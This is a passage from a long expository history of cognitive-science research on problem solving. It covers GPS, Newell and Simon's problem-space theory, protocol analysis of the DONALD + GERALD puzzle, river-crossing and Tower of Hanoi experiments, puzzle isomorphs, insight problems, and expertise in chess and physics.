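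| Three coins: make all the coins match in exactly three moves | Which side of each coin is up, and how many moves have been made | Turning over two coins |
| Integration | A mathematical expression | Rules of calculus and algebra |
| Parsing a sentence | A string of words and phrases | Rules of grammar |

The other four were a second river crossing, proofs in a richer logic that can express "all" and "some", continuing a series of letters, and the bridges of Königsberg. The goal of the last puzzle is to cross each of seven bridges exactly once in a single walk, which is impossible, so GPS searched without success.

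Before GPS could start on a task, someone had to specify the starting state, the goal, the operators, the differences, the ranking of the differences and, where necessary, the table of connections. In *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (1967), Ernst and Newell described the main difficulty as finding a notation flexible enough to express many kinds of problem, but regular enough for the program to find differences and apply operators in all of them. The rules of logic, for example, are pairs of patterns, but a boat trip in a river-crossing puzzle is easier to describe as a condition and a change in numbers. In integration, the goal is any expression without an integral sign. Ernst extended the program's notation to cover such cases.

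Whether GPS can solve the Tower of Hanoi depends on how its definitions rank the disks. Suppose there are three disks on the first peg, the goal is to move them to the third, and the definitions rank the position of the largest disk first. GPS tries to move the largest disk and finds two others in the way. It therefore makes a subgoal of getting the middle disk to the second peg, which requires moving the smallest disk first. The program can solve the puzzle this way in seven moves, the minimum. If the smallest disk ranked first instead, GPS would begin by putting that disk on the third peg. It could then move the middle disk there only by taking the smallest one off again. Because that would undo the result it ranked as most important, GPS would reject the subgoal and get stuck. The core of the program is the same in both cases, so much of the insight comes from the person who ranks the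 disks.

GPS can fairly be called general in the sense its inventors intended, because one set of methods worked on puzzles, calculus and grammar. But a person who meets a new puzzle also has to decide what to keep track of and what counts as progress, and GPS did not model those decisions. *In Pursuit of Mind* notes that the program never directly addressed the choice of a problem space, meaning the states and operators to search.

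### Why the work ended

One reason was practical. Ernst and Newell reported that the program took up a large part of the computer's memory, and that the structures it built while solving a problem quickly used up the rest. The program could therefore handle only modest problems. Ernst and Newell did not think larger computers would remove the conceptual difficulties.

*Problems with GPS*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Texas, lists several weaknesses of the General Problem Solver. The difference between the present state and the goal may be a poor guide to action. For instance, knowing that you want to checkmate your opponent doesn't tell you how to open a game of chess. Achieving a subgoal can undo something achieved earlier and send the program into a loop. People also often want several things at once, such as to climb Mount Everest and live to tell about it.

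Newell and Simon found another problem with GPS when they had people solve puzzles in which each letter stands for a digit, such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. They drew the protocols as problem behavior graphs, which show the states a person visited in order. Many of the choices in these graphs did not come from comparing the present state with the goal. Someone who knows that D is 5 sees at once that D + D ends in 0, so T is 0, whatever else they were trying to do. GPS was badly suited to this because once one of its methods had started on a subgoal, it kept working deeper into it regardless of what the rest of the program was doing.

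Newell and Simon concluded that a person's knowledge is better described as many small rules, each applying whenever its conditions are met. A program made of such rules is a production system. Newell was already working intensively on production systems in the 1960s, before the book on GPS came out. According to Simon, Newell concentrated increasingly on the limitations of the early programs. Means-ends analysis remained, but as one method among several.

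## The theory of problem spaces in Human Problem Solving, 1972

Newell and Simon published their book *Human Problem Solving* in 1972. Most of its 920 pages analyze how people worked on three kinds of task: logic proofs, chess positions, and puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Simon and Newell had already summarized the theory in their 1971 article, which they based on the book's final chapter. They reduced it to four propositions:

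1. A few broad characteristics of the human thinking system are the same for every person and every task.
2. These characteristics are enough to determine that a person represents a task as a problem space and solves it there.
3. The structure of the task determines which problem spaces are possible.
4. The structure of the problem space determines which strategies are possible.

Means-ends analysis is not on this list because Simon and Newell now saw it as only one of several ways people use the information in a problem space.

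### A slow system with a small memory

The first proposition refers to limits on speed and memory. Simon and Newell took their estimates mainly from simple laboratory tasks:

| Characteristic | Estimate | Kind of experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of short-term memory | About seven symbols | Repeating a list immediately after hearing it |
| Time to move a symbol into or out of short-term memory | About 200 milliseconds | Searching down lists, simple arithmetic |
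| Time to store a symbol in long-term memory | 5 to 10 seconds | Learning by rote |

Newell and Simon treated the capacity of long-term memory as unlimited. They also held that people think serially, carrying out one process at a time, except in the first stages of seeing and hearing, which handle many things at once. For other processes, they argued that no one had observed a subject rapidly searching separate parts of a problem at the same time.

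These limits rule out methods that suit a computer. A program that stores a state in milliseconds can keep a long list of states and always continue from the best one. People who think aloud reach only about ten new states a minute, by Simon and Newell's estimate, and can't keep many old ones in mind, so a problem with a few thousand states might as well have infinitely many. Most people find even the Tower of Hanoi with five disks very difficult, though it has only 243 arrangements. At ten states a minute, someone could visit all of them in under half an hour, but only if they remembered which ones they had already tried.

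This is a good argument that human search has to be selective. It supports the second proposition less well, because a slow thinker with an enormous long-term memory might also solve a problem by remembering something similar. De Groot's chess masters, who found strong moves much sooner than amateurs, may have partly done this. Simon and Newell could count such memories as heuristics for where to look, but search explains less the more a solver relies on them.

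Simon and Newell admitted that they had learned little else about the system. Their explanation was that people adapt to whatever task they face, so their behavior mostly reflects the task. Watching someone add up a bill correctly teaches us how addition works, but almost nothing about the brain. The system's limits become visible only when a task strains them.

### The task and the solver's version of it

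Simon and Newell called the experimenter's complete description of a problem the task environment. The problem space is the way a particular person represents the task to work on it, and a state in that space is what the person knows at a given moment and can recall in a fraction of a second. States in the Game of 24 were just sets of numbers, but a state in a problem space can also include a partial conclusion, such as that a certain digit must be odd.

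*Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1988) describes a child's solution to a river puzzle that shows how the two can differ. Three men called Large, Medium and Small weigh 200, 120 and 80 pounds, and they have to cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. VanLehn gave the puzzle to a nine-year-old girl. Because she talked almost entirely about who was sailing where, he inferred that her states recorded only which bank each man and the boat were on, and that her only operator was sailing a permitted group across. She mentioned only legal boatloads, so she had apparently turned the weight limit into a list of possible groups before she started: Large alone, Medium alone, Small alone, or Medium and Small together. Her version of the problem left out the current, the oars and the total weight on each bank.

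The choice of problem space can matter more than the search. Simon and Newell gave the example of a tennis club that wants to pair 109 players in a knockout tournament with as few matches as possible. Treating the problem as a choice among all possible pairings leads to a hopeless search. But each match eliminates exactly one player, so someone who tracks only the number of players left can see without searching that any arrangement takes 108 matches.

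The example also illustrates the third and fourth propositions. The second representation works only because every match in the tournament eliminates one player. Once a person adopts it, the natural strategy is to count, whereas a person who thinks in terms of pairings can only compare pairings.

### DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT

Newell and Simon analyzed this letter puzzle more closely than any other. No two letters can stand for the same digit:

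```
column     6 5 4 3 2 1

           D O N A L D
         + G E R A L D
         -------------
           R O B E R T
```

The experimenter tells the solver that D is 5. That leaves nine letters and nine digits, which can be matched in 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 362,880 ways. A person who tested five a minute without a break would need about fifty days to try them all. Many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less, because they can deduce most of the digits:

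| Column | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1: D + D = T | 5 + 5 = 10 | T = 0, and 1 carries into column 2 |
| 2: L + L = R | Twice a number is even, and the carry makes it odd | R is odd |
| 6: D + G = R | The answer has only six digits, so nothing carries out of this column, and G can't be 0 because T is | R is greater than 5, so it is 7 or 9 |
| 5: O + E = O | Adding E and any carry leaves O unchanged, so together they make 0 or 10, and E can't be 0 | E = 9, with 1 carried in and 1 carried out |
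| 6 again | E has taken 9, so R is 7, and 5 + G + 1 = 7 | R = 7, G = 1 |
| 3: A + A = E | 9 is odd, so column 2 must carry 1, and A + A + 1 = 9 | A = 4 |
| 2 again | L + L + 1 = 17 | L = 8 |
| 4: N + R = B | Column 5 needs a carry, so N + 7 = B + 10, and only 2, 3 and 6 are left | N = 6, B = 3, O = 2 |

The sum is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970. Simon and Newell described the heuristic behind these steps as working first on the column most constrained by what the solver already knows. This removes nearly all the trial and error and reduces how much the solver has to remember, since a person can write each digit into the sum as soon as it is certain.

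Subjects who solved the puzzle found the digits in roughly the same order: T, then E and R, then A and L, then G, then N and B, and finally O. Simon and Newell took this as important evidence that people are serial thinkers with a small short-term memory. But anyone who reasons as in the table has to find T before E, and E before R, however much they can remember. The order shows that these people were deducing rather than guessing, but it is much weaker evidence about their memory.

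The deductions also depend on the solver's problem space. To see that R is odd, a person has to think about carries and about odd and even numbers, not just about which digit goes with which letter. According to Scott H. Young, a writer on learning who has summarized the book, subjects who knew a lot about addition formed a space that included these ideas. Some of the less knowledgeable subjects tried random combinations and gave up, while others went through dozens of spaces, none of which suited the puzzle.

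### Production systems

Newell and Simon used production systems to write down a person's strategy. Poplog's textbook page *Production Systems* describes three parts: a working memory that holds the current facts, a set of rules, and an interpreter that decides which rule to apply. Each rule, or production, has a condition and an action. In the simplest version, the interpreter goes down an ordered list of rules and carries out the action of the first one whose condition fits the working memory. The action changes the working memory, and the interpreter starts again.

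Waterman and Newell (1971), in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*, printed simplified versions of four rules that Newell had inferred for one subject, S3. The list below puts them into plain English and keeps the original numbers:

- Rule 1: if you know the digit for a letter, find a column that contains the letter and work on that column.
- Rule 2: if you want the value of a particular letter, find a column that contains it and work on that column to learn about the letter.
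- Rule 9: if you want the values of a group of letters, pick one of them and make its value your goal.
- Rule 11: if you have inferred the digit for a letter, check that the letter is allowed to have it.

The rules don't refer to one another and interact only through working memory, so a theorist can add one without rewriting the rest. Simon and Newell thought this made production systems a more plausible model of the mind than an ordinary program, which may do nothing useful if a single part fails. A chess player who learns to notice a new feature of a position, for instance, could acquire a new rule with that feature as its condition. Newell and Simon acknowledged that productions resemble the behaviorists' links between stimulus and response, but the condition of a production tests what the person knows, which can include goals and conclusions as well as things in view.

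### One subject's twenty minutes

S3 worked on DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT for about twenty minutes while talking. The instructions were to say whatever came to mind, "however fragmentary, trivial, apparently irrelevant, impolitic, or indiscreet", and the experimenter would say "please talk" after any silence longer than a moment. The transcript runs to more than 280 short phrases. Newell's analysis takes up 95 pages of the book, according to *The Problems with Problem Solving* (Ohlsson, 2012). Ohlsson, a psychologist who trained in the method at Carnegie Mellon, divides it into four steps.

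The first step is to work out the subject's problem space from what the subject talks about. In Waterman and Newell's simplified version, S3 could know seven kinds of thing about a letter or a carry: that it equals a given digit, that S3 has assumed it does, that the digit is possible for it, that it is larger than the digit, that it is smaller, that it is odd, and that it is even. S3's four operators were working on a column, assuming a value, listing possible values, and checking whether a value is allowed.

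The second step is to trace the subject's path through this space and draw it as a problem behavior graph. Each point on the graph is a state of knowledge, and each line is an operator. Time runs from left to right and then down, and a subject who returns to an earlier state starts a new line below it. S3's first 25 phrases produce this much of the graph:

```
D = 5 --[column 1]--> T = 0, carry 1 --[column 2]--> R is odd
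                           |
                           +--[column 2 again]--> R is odd
```

The lower line records S3 going over column 2 a second time to justify the conclusion that R is odd. S3 explained that "any two numbers added together has to be an even number". This is true of two equal numbers, such as the two L's, but not of every pair. The analyst has to use knowledge of the puzzle to decide what S3 meant.

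When a subject runs into a contradiction, the graph backs up further. In an example that Waterman and Newell made up, a solver who already has G = 4 assumes that L is 3, which makes R equal to 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. But column 6 makes R equal to 5 + 4 = 9. The solver returns to the state before the assumption and tries another value for L.

The third step is to find rules that choose the same operators as the subject did, by looking for what the states in which the subject used an operator have in common. The fourth is to run the rules as a program and compare the result with the graph. The four rules above take this path through S3's opening:

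1. D is 5, so rule 1 goes to column 1, which gives T = 0 and a carry of 1.
2. Rule 11 checks that T can be 0.
3. T is now known, so rule 1 looks for another column with a T and finds none.
4. Rule 9 picks R from the remaining letters.
5. Rule 2 goes to column 2, which shows that R is odd.

Step 3 matches S3's question, "Now, do I have any other T's?" and the answer, "No." S3 said nothing that corresponds to step 2. S3 also noticed the D in column 6 at this point and put a 5 there, which the program's steps leave out. The rules reproduce two of the three uses of an operator on the graph. The other is the second look at column 2, which Waterman and Newell said needed further rules. The four rules also don't determine the order in which they fire, since that depends on the rest of the system.

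A set of rules must be small to explain a protocol. Waterman and Newell pointed out that anyone can reproduce a protocol perfectly by writing a separate rule for every state in it, but such a list only repeats the data. Ohlsson explains that analysts therefore judge a set of rules partly by how few rules it needs for the number of states it covers, and partly by the proportion of the subject's steps it reproduces.

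The rules are more precise about when S3 works on a column than about what S3 concludes from it. Waterman and Newell listed 70 occasions on which S3 processed a column, with the facts S3 used and the conclusions S3 reached. Newell and Simon had derived two programs for the column-processing operator by hand, but neither fully accounted for the 70 cases. This gap matters because most of S3's progress came from working on columns.

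It is also hard to tell how much of the result came from the analyst, because the person who reads the transcript, draws the graph and writes the rules knows what the theory expects. Waterman and Newell wanted to automate the work partly for this reason and partly because it was slow. Their first program, PAS-I, produced problem behavior graphs from phrases that a person had already separated. It could not yet write the rules, and it needed the problem space as input. Waterman and Newell had not checked whether a different graph would fit the same words equally well.

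### Logic and chess

Subjects who proved theorems in logic often used means-ends analysis, while those who solved the letter puzzle mostly worked forward from what they had just learned. Newell and Simon thus found different strategies in different problem spaces, as one would expect from their fourth proposition.

The chess studies give better evidence for the memory limits than the order of the digits does. De Groot had found that players follow one line of moves until they can judge the resulting position, then go back to the position on the board and start another line, often returning to an earlier line and following it further. He called this progressive deepening. Chess does not force players to search this way, and other methods are more efficient. MATER, a program George Baylor and Simon wrote to find checkmates, kept a list of positions and repeatedly explored the most promising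 one. To do the same, a person would have to store a series of positions in long-term memory, at several seconds a symbol, whereas returning to the position on the board takes almost no memory. A small short-term memory is therefore a good explanation for why the players used a less efficient search.

When solvers have their latest state written down, as in logic and letter arithmetic, they usually continue from it and back up only when they are in serious trouble.

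### What the theory leaves open

Once a psychologist has worked out a person's problem space and rules, the theory predicts each step the person will take. Before that, it predicts much less. It implies that people will follow one line of search at a time, examine few states, and seldom return to states they would have to remember, but it does not predict which problem space a particular person will adopt. It also cannot average over several people, because two subjects may represent the same puzzle differently.

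The theory also leaves out errors, which Waterman and Newell assumed to be rare and unpredictable because people apply their operators reliably. Newell and Simon assumed that solvers learn little or nothing while they work, and VanLehn defends this simplification as a useful start. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, argued that the framework needs a notion of strength to account for how people vary in what they do and improve with practice.

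The theory's largest gap is that it doesn't explain where the problem space comes from. S3 arrived at the puzzle ready to think about carries and odd numbers, and the theory starts after that point. Critics complained about this, and also that Newell and Simon had tested the theory in detail on only three tasks, all highly structured. Newell and Simon accepted that they had only "fragmentary and conjectural answers" to the question of where representations come from.

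Newell and Simon did reject a stronger objection, that the real problem solving ends once a person has chosen a space. If that were true, a person who had solved one letter puzzle would find the next one trivial, because the same space would serve for both. Subjects who worked through a series of chess, logic or letter problems did not find the later ones trivial. This shows that search is part of problem solving, but not that it is the harder part, and for the tennis tournament it clearly isn't.

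Simon and Newell listed six possible sources for a problem space: the instructions, experience of the same task, experience of similar tasks, general methods such as means-ends analysis, general procedures for turning instructions into a new space, and what a person learns while solving the problem. They thought the instructions mattered most for people new to a task. The layout of DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, for instance, strongly suggests replacing letters with digits and thinking about addition. They had no direct evidence for the last two sources, only common sense. Their evidence for the others came mostly from comparing the space a subject was already using with the information the subject had, since no one had yet observed a person constructing a space.

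Tom Williams and Donald Williams, doctoral students at Carnegie, had each written a program that could take on new tasks. Tom Williams's program read simplified rules for card and board games and could then play them legally, if not well. Donald Williams's program studied worked examples from aptitude tests, such as sequences of letters to continue, and built its own procedures for solving similar items. Simon and Newell compared these programs to the Logic Theorist because they showed that a machine could do the task, without showing that people do it the same way. Forty years later, Ohlsson still considered heuristic search in a problem space the best account of how people solve unfamiliar problems, but called it "seriously incomplete" because no one had explained where the spaces and strategies come from.

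## What experiments with puzzles showed about people, 1973 to 1990

Newell and Simon had studied a few people in great detail. In the 1970s psychologists began giving one puzzle to dozens of people and comparing their average behavior with that of a search model. They preferred puzzles whose instructions gave solvers almost everything they needed, so that people would represent the problem in much the same way. VanLehn calls such tasks knowledge-lean. GPS had already worked on two of them, the Tower of Hanoi and the river crossing, and researchers have since given both to language models.

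### The Tower of Hanoi

The solver has three pegs and, as in the version that GPS solved, may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger one on a smaller one. The solution is recursive, which means that it contains smaller copies of the same problem. To move n disks from the left peg to the right:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the right peg.
3. Move the n − 1 disks from the middle peg to the right peg.

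Moving n disks takes M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 moves. One disk takes one move, so two disks take 3, three take 7, five take 31, and n disks take 2ⁿ − 1. No shorter solution exists, because the largest disk can't move until all the others are together on the spare peg, and afterwards they all have to be moved back on top of it.

The recursion also determines the first move, which people often get wrong. With three disks, the two smaller ones must be on the middle peg before the largest can move, so the smallest has to go to the right peg first. According to Öllinger and Goel, most people reason that the largest disk must reach the right peg first, so they keep that peg clear and put the smallest disk in the middle. This avoids an obvious conflict with the goal, but they then need extra moves.

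In 1975 Simon analyzed four strategies for solving the Tower of Hanoi. *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited* (Reed, 2015) compares them by the demands they make on perception and short-term memory. One strategy uses subgoals, as the recursive solution does, and the solver has to remember which ones are unfinished. Another follows a fixed pattern: on odd-numbered moves the solver moves the smallest disk, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on even-numbered moves makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The other two rely on looking at the pegs to see which disk is in the way.

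The subgoal strategy and the pattern produce the same moves, so a person's moves can't show which one they used, but other evidence can. Reed cites a 2010 study by Patsenko and Altmann, who concluded from response times and eye movements that solvers recognize a small tower as a single object, and that seeing a new one prompts them to plan how to move it.

Yuichiro Anzai and Simon reported in 1979 how one person improved over four attempts at the five-disk puzzle. She first searched cautiously, later set herself subgoals for particular disks, and finally thought about moving whole stacks. According to Ruiz and Newell, explanations of this change had typically assumed that the solver already knew the general method of means-ends analysis and searched only among positions of the disks.

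### Why people stall at the river

The usual river-crossing puzzle has three missionaries, three cannibals and a boat that holds two. Someone must row it each way, and the rule against outnumbering applies only on a bank where there are missionaries. Many experimenters used hobbits and orcs instead, with the same rules. One of the shortest solutions takes 11 crossings:

| Crossing | In the boat | Left bank afterwards | Right bank afterwards |
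|---|---|---|---|
| 1, over | CC | MMMC | CC |
| 2, back | C | MMMCC | C |
| 3, over | CC | MMM | CCC |
| 4, back | C | MMMC | CC |
| 5, over | MM | MC | MMCC |
| 6, back | MC | MMCC | MC |
| 7, over | MM | CC | MMMC |
| 8, back | C | CCC | MMM |
| 9, over | CC | C | MMMCC |
| 10, back | C | CC | MMMC |
| 11, over | CC | none | MMMCCC |

The puzzle is harder than its problem space suggests. The space hardly branches, and at most states the solver can only go forward or undo the last crossing. Yet in an experiment reported in *Lasting Reductions in Illegal Moves Following an Increase in Their Cost* (Knowles and Delaney, 2005), 6 of 70 students failed to solve it within 20 minutes. The other 64 returned to the states just before crossings 3 and 6 far more often than to the rest, and made more illegal moves there. John Thomas, James Greeno, and Robin Jeffries and colleagues had found much the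 same in the 1970s.

Crossing 6 seems to undo progress. Four of the six travelers are on the right bank, and somebody has to take the boat back. A solver using means-ends analysis would send one person, since that keeps the most people across. But if one missionary goes, the cannibals outnumber the remaining missionary on the right bank, and if one cannibal goes, they outnumber the missionary on the left. The solver has to send back two people, which no other return crossing in the solution requires. Sending two missionaries reverses crossing 5. Sending one of each is correct, but it leaves only two people across, as many as after the first crossing.

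Crossing 3 looks like a dead end for another reason. It puts all three cannibals on the right bank, where it seems no missionary could safely join them. The solver has to see that one cannibal will row back on the next move.

Knowles and Delaney point out that these states also offer more ways to break the rules. Before crossing 6, three of the five possible boatloads are illegal. Some errors there would occur even if people chose at random, so means-ends analysis can't explain all of them. It more easily explains the reluctance to send two people back.

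Simon and Reed (1976), in *Modeling strategy shifts in a problem-solving task*, used a larger version, with five missionaries, five cannibals and a boat for three. Its shortest solution also takes 11 crossings, but its problem space has more branches and a blind alley. People needed about 30 moves without help, and about 20 when given the hint that at some point three cannibals would be across the river alone without the boat.

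Simon and Reed proposed that people changed strategy. People first tried to keep equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on each bank, which is a sensible way to obey the rule but leads into the blind alley. Their model then switched to a means-ends strategy of moving as many people over as possible and bringing back as few as possible. The hint made the switch come sooner, because three cannibals cannot be alone on the far bank while the banks are balanced. The same kind of hint made no difference in the three-pair puzzle, which, as Reed notes, lacks the hazards of the larger one.

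Subgoals don't always help. In a 1966 study that Reed cites, people took longer on some problems when they had a subgoal, because they reached it and then had to work out what to do next.

### How far the search models fitted

Jeffries, Polson and colleagues (1977), in *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems*, tested four versions of the puzzle with different cover stories. People made about the same number of legal moves in all four, but the number of illegal moves differed greatly. In their model, the solver chooses moves by means-ends analysis, remembers some of the states already visited, and checks imperfectly whether moves are legal. The model accounted for both legal and illegal moves in every version. The cover story apparently affected how well people noticed that a move broke the rules, but not how they searched.

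Schmalhofer and Polson (1986), in *A production system model for human problem solving*, report, however, that the model could not account for the five-pair puzzle without special assumptions. In the model, a solver goes through the possible moves in a fixed order and works out where each would lead. If people do this, showing them the moves and their results should make the puzzle easier by freeing short-term memory. Schmalhofer and Polson gave the puzzle to 120 students. Two groups of 40 saw a list of every possible move and its result, in two different orders, and a third group saw no list. All three groups needed 27 or 28 legal moves on average and took equally long over each move. Schmalhofer and Polson concluded that people ignored the list and don't normally work out the result of a move before making it.

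Their own model was a production system of eleven rules. At each step it proposed a move, sometimes to balance the banks and sometimes to get people across, then filtered out moves that were illegal or went backward. It predicted that the third group would make an average of 28.9 legal moves and 6.5 illegal ones, and the actual averages were 27.1 and 5.8. It also fitted two other river crossings whose problem spaces had quite different shapes. But six adjustable probabilities determined how often some of its rules applied, and such a model predicts a group's average behavior. It can't predict one particular person's next step, as Newell and Simon had tried to do with S3.

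Illegal moves also turned out to depend on more than memory overload, which Jeffries and colleagues had considered their main cause. In Knowles and Delaney's second experiment, some students had to rate ten words for pleasantness after every illegal move on their first attempt at the puzzle, a dull task that took about half a minute. Over two attempts they averaged 2.35 illegal moves, against 6.48 for students without the penalty. Both groups made about the same number of legal moves. The penalty did not reduce the load on memory, so many of the errors must have come from not bothering to check.

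### The same puzzle in different words

Two puzzles are isomorphic if each state and move in one corresponds to exactly one state and move in the other. Hayes and Simon (1977) rewrote the three-disk Tower of Hanoi as isomorphic stories about monsters holding globes. In one story the monsters pass the globes to each other, and in another they keep their globes and change the sizes.

| | Tower of Hanoi | Passing globes | Changing globes |
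|---|---|---|---|
| In place of a disk | Disk | Globe | Monster |
| In place of a peg | Peg | Monster | Size of the globe |
| What may move | Only the top disk on a peg | Only the largest globe a monster is holding | If two globes are the same size, only the one held by the larger monster |
| What is forbidden | Putting a disk on a smaller one | Passing a globe to a monster who holds a larger one | Changing a globe to the size of one that a larger monster holds |

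All three versions of the puzzle have the same 27 states, connected in the same way. A program that searched these states would do the same amount of work on each version, but people find some versions harder than others. Most people solved the disk version in under two minutes, while the passing version took about 14 minutes and the changing version about half an hour. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) extended the comparison to more isomorphs, and the hardest took up to sixteen times as long as the easiest.

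They traced the difference to the rules. With disks, anyone can see which one is on top, and the rule against putting a large disk on a small one is easy to remember. In the changing version, solvers had to imagine sizes and compare monsters just to find out whether a move was legal, which took up the short-term memory they needed for planning. Solvers spent most of their time on moves that brought them no closer to the solution. Once they could apply the rules without much effort, they finished in a quick run of correct moves.

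Experiments that made the rules easier to handle also support this account. People solved a different puzzle faster, and with less backtracking, when Kotovsky and Simon (1990) showed them every legal move at each state. In *Thinking With a Mouse*, people who could move things around on a screen solved the changing version in half the time that others took with pencil and paper. Help with the rules matters only when the rules are what makes a puzzle hard, so Kotovsky and Simon's result is compatible with that of Schmalhofer and Polson, whose students ignored a list of moves. Working out a legal boatload is much easier than working out which monster may change its globe.

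People also failed to notice that two puzzles were alike. In 1974 Reed, with George Ernst and Ranan Banerji, paired the missionaries and cannibals puzzle with one about three jealous husbands who cross a river with their wives. No wife may be with another man unless her husband is there. Solving the husbands puzzle first helped people solve the missionaries puzzle only when the experimenters explained how the two corresponded.

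These results fit poorly with a theory that explains problem solving mainly as search. Newell and Simon had allowed for them in principle, since they expected the instructions to shape a person's problem space. But their theory did not predict that changing a puzzle's story would increase the time needed to solve it from two minutes to half an hour. VanLehn divides problem solving into understanding, which produces the problem space, and search, which uses it, and notes that people often alternate between them, for example by rereading the problem after a few moves. The isomorphs show that understanding can take up most of the time even when the instructions are complete.

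### The checkerboard with two corners missing

Sometimes people can't solve a problem by searching the problem space they start with, however long they search. In one puzzle, people must decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover a 64-square checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners missing. Most people start placing dominoes, physically or mentally, and keep failing. They can't conclude much from these failures, because the number of possible arrangements is enormous.

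The 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining squares. Opposite corners have the same color, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each color, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. This proof requires no search through arrangements, but the solver has to switch from placing dominoes to counting colors.

Craig Kaplan and Simon (1990) asked how people make that change. One of their subjects, a graduate student, worked on the problem for eighteen hours without solving it. Kaplan and Simon gave each group a board that was blank, colored, or labeled on alternate squares with either "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". The words "bread" and "butter" draw attention to the pairing of adjacent squares, and people with that board solved the problem about twice as fast as those with the blank one and needed fewer hints.

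Kaplan and Simon treated the insight as a search for a new problem space, guided by the heuristic of noticing what stays the same across failed attempts. When someone covers all but two squares, those two always have the same color. Noticing this gives a solver a reason to think about color, and from there the proof is close. This account partly addresses the Gestalt psychologists' complaint, since it describes something a solver does before seeing the problem differently.

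*What makes an insight problem?* objects that the account may not apply to other insight problems, and in many of them nothing so useful stays constant across failures. Wertheimer's triangle, for example, has no series of failed attempts to compare. It is also unclear how the solver picks out the color of the two squares from everything else that stays the same, such as the number of dominoes.

Later work has tended to combine search with a change of representation. In a puzzle devised by the Gestalt psychologist George Katona, people have to turn five matchstick squares into four by moving three sticks. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* describes a test on 168 people in which a hint that narrowed the search had little effect on its own, and neither did a hint toward a new way of seeing the figure.

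### What experts know

The theory had trouble explaining how quickly De Groot's chess masters found strong moves. To study what players see in the first few seconds, William Chase and Simon (1973) showed a position to a master, a good club player and a beginner for five seconds, then asked each to rebuild it from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about sixteen pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others.

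The master therefore did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon proposed that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, such as a castled king with the pawns in front of it. To find the chunks, they timed players putting pieces on the board. Pieces placed within about two seconds of each other tended to defend each other or stand close together, while a longer pause usually came before an unrelated group. This fits the small short-term memory of the 1972 theory, because a master who can hold only a few symbols at a time remembers far more of the board if each symbol stands for several pieces.

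A chunk can also suggest a move. On this view, a master who recognizes a position knows where to search, which would explain why strong players lose relatively little strength when they play fast or against many opponents at once. But Connors and colleagues found that grandmasters also search faster than weaker players, so recognition doesn't fully explain their skill. Chase and Simon had tested only three people, and later experiments found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards.

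Jill Larkin, John McDermott, Dorothea Simon and Herbert Simon (1980) found a similar contrast in physics. Experts solved simple textbook problems about motion in around a quarter of the time that novices needed, and worked in the opposite direction. Suppose a car starts from rest, accelerates steadily and covers 100 meters in 10 seconds, and the problem asks for its final speed. A novice starts from the unknown:

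1. The final speed is acceleration × time, but the acceleration is missing.
2. Distance is ½ × acceleration × time², so the acceleration is 2 × 100 ÷ 10² = 2 meters per second squared.
3. The final speed is 2 × 10 = 20 meters per second.

An expert starts from what is given. The average speed is 100 meters ÷ 10 seconds = 10 meters per second. A car accelerating steadily from rest ends at twice its average speed, so the answer is 20 meters per second.

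The novice uses means-ends analysis and makes finding the acceleration a subgoal because the first formula needs it. The expert recognizes the next step from the situation and so does not need subgoals. Larkin and colleagues wrote a production system for each, and in the expert's system, a rule fires as soon as its conditions hold. Working forward is efficient only for someone who knows which quantities will be useful. On hard problems, where experts lack that knowledge, they set subgoals too.

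VanLehn summarizes the idea as the replacement of search by recognition, but points out its weakness as a theory. Programs could model the steps, pauses and even eye movements of people solving puzzles, but by 1988 nobody had a comparable model of experts in subjects that require extensive knowledge. Listing what an expert knows helps explain the expert's behavior but doesn't explain how the expert learned it, so VanLehn concludes that the best theory of expert problem solving would be a theory of learning.

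### Memory limits and the choice of subproblems

The puzzle experiments repeatedly suggested that short-term memory was the main limit on people's problem solving, but the models usually treated it as a limit on search. In *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose* (2025), Cheyette, Chen and colleagues proposed that people also use their sense of this limit to decide which part of a problem to work on. They tested this with the computer game Minesweeper, in which a number on a square shows how many neighboring squares hide mines.

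In their first experiment, 114 people worked on twelve partly solved boards in an order the experimenters chose. Some people could still see the answers to earlier squares, and others could not. Both groups began equally well, but those who couldn't see the earlier answers became less accurate as they worked through a board. People started better with an order designed to keep memory load low than with an unhelpful one, though those given the unhelpful order caught up somewhat if the earlier answers stayed on the board.

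The model works on a few clues at a time and keeps a list of the arrangements of mines that fit them. A clue of 1 next to three hidden squares leaves 3 possible arrangements out of 8. There are 56 ways to choose 3 arrangements from 8, so the model counts this list as taking log₂ 56, or about 5.8 bits, of memory. If the same clue touches five hidden squares, 5 arrangements out of 32 remain, and the list takes 17.6 bits. When the list exceeds the model's capacity, the model deletes arrangements at random, which can lead to a false conclusion. Before adding a clue, it estimates how much information it would gain, how much it would lose from memory and how long the step would take. If the gain doesn't justify the loss and the time, it switches to another subproblem.

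In the second experiment, 55 people solved the same boards in any order, but saw only a three-by-three window of squares that they moved with the mouse, which showed where they were looking. The model fitted their play best with a memory capacity of 13.8 bits. Cheyette and colleagues fitted the full model, and versions that each lacked one part, to half of the data and tested them on the other half. Removing the memory limit worsened the predictions much more than any other change. A version that kept the limit but did not account for forgetting when choosing subproblems predicted better than the one with unlimited memory, but still much worse than the full model.

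The full model was good at predicting how many errors people had made at each moment (a correlation of 0.87), but worse at predicting which squares they would get wrong (0.49) or how long they would look at each one (0.54). The figure of 13.8 bits can't be compared directly with Simon and Newell's seven symbols, because it depends on how the model stores possibilities. A person who remembers "one mine among these five" as a single fact needs far less memory than the model does.

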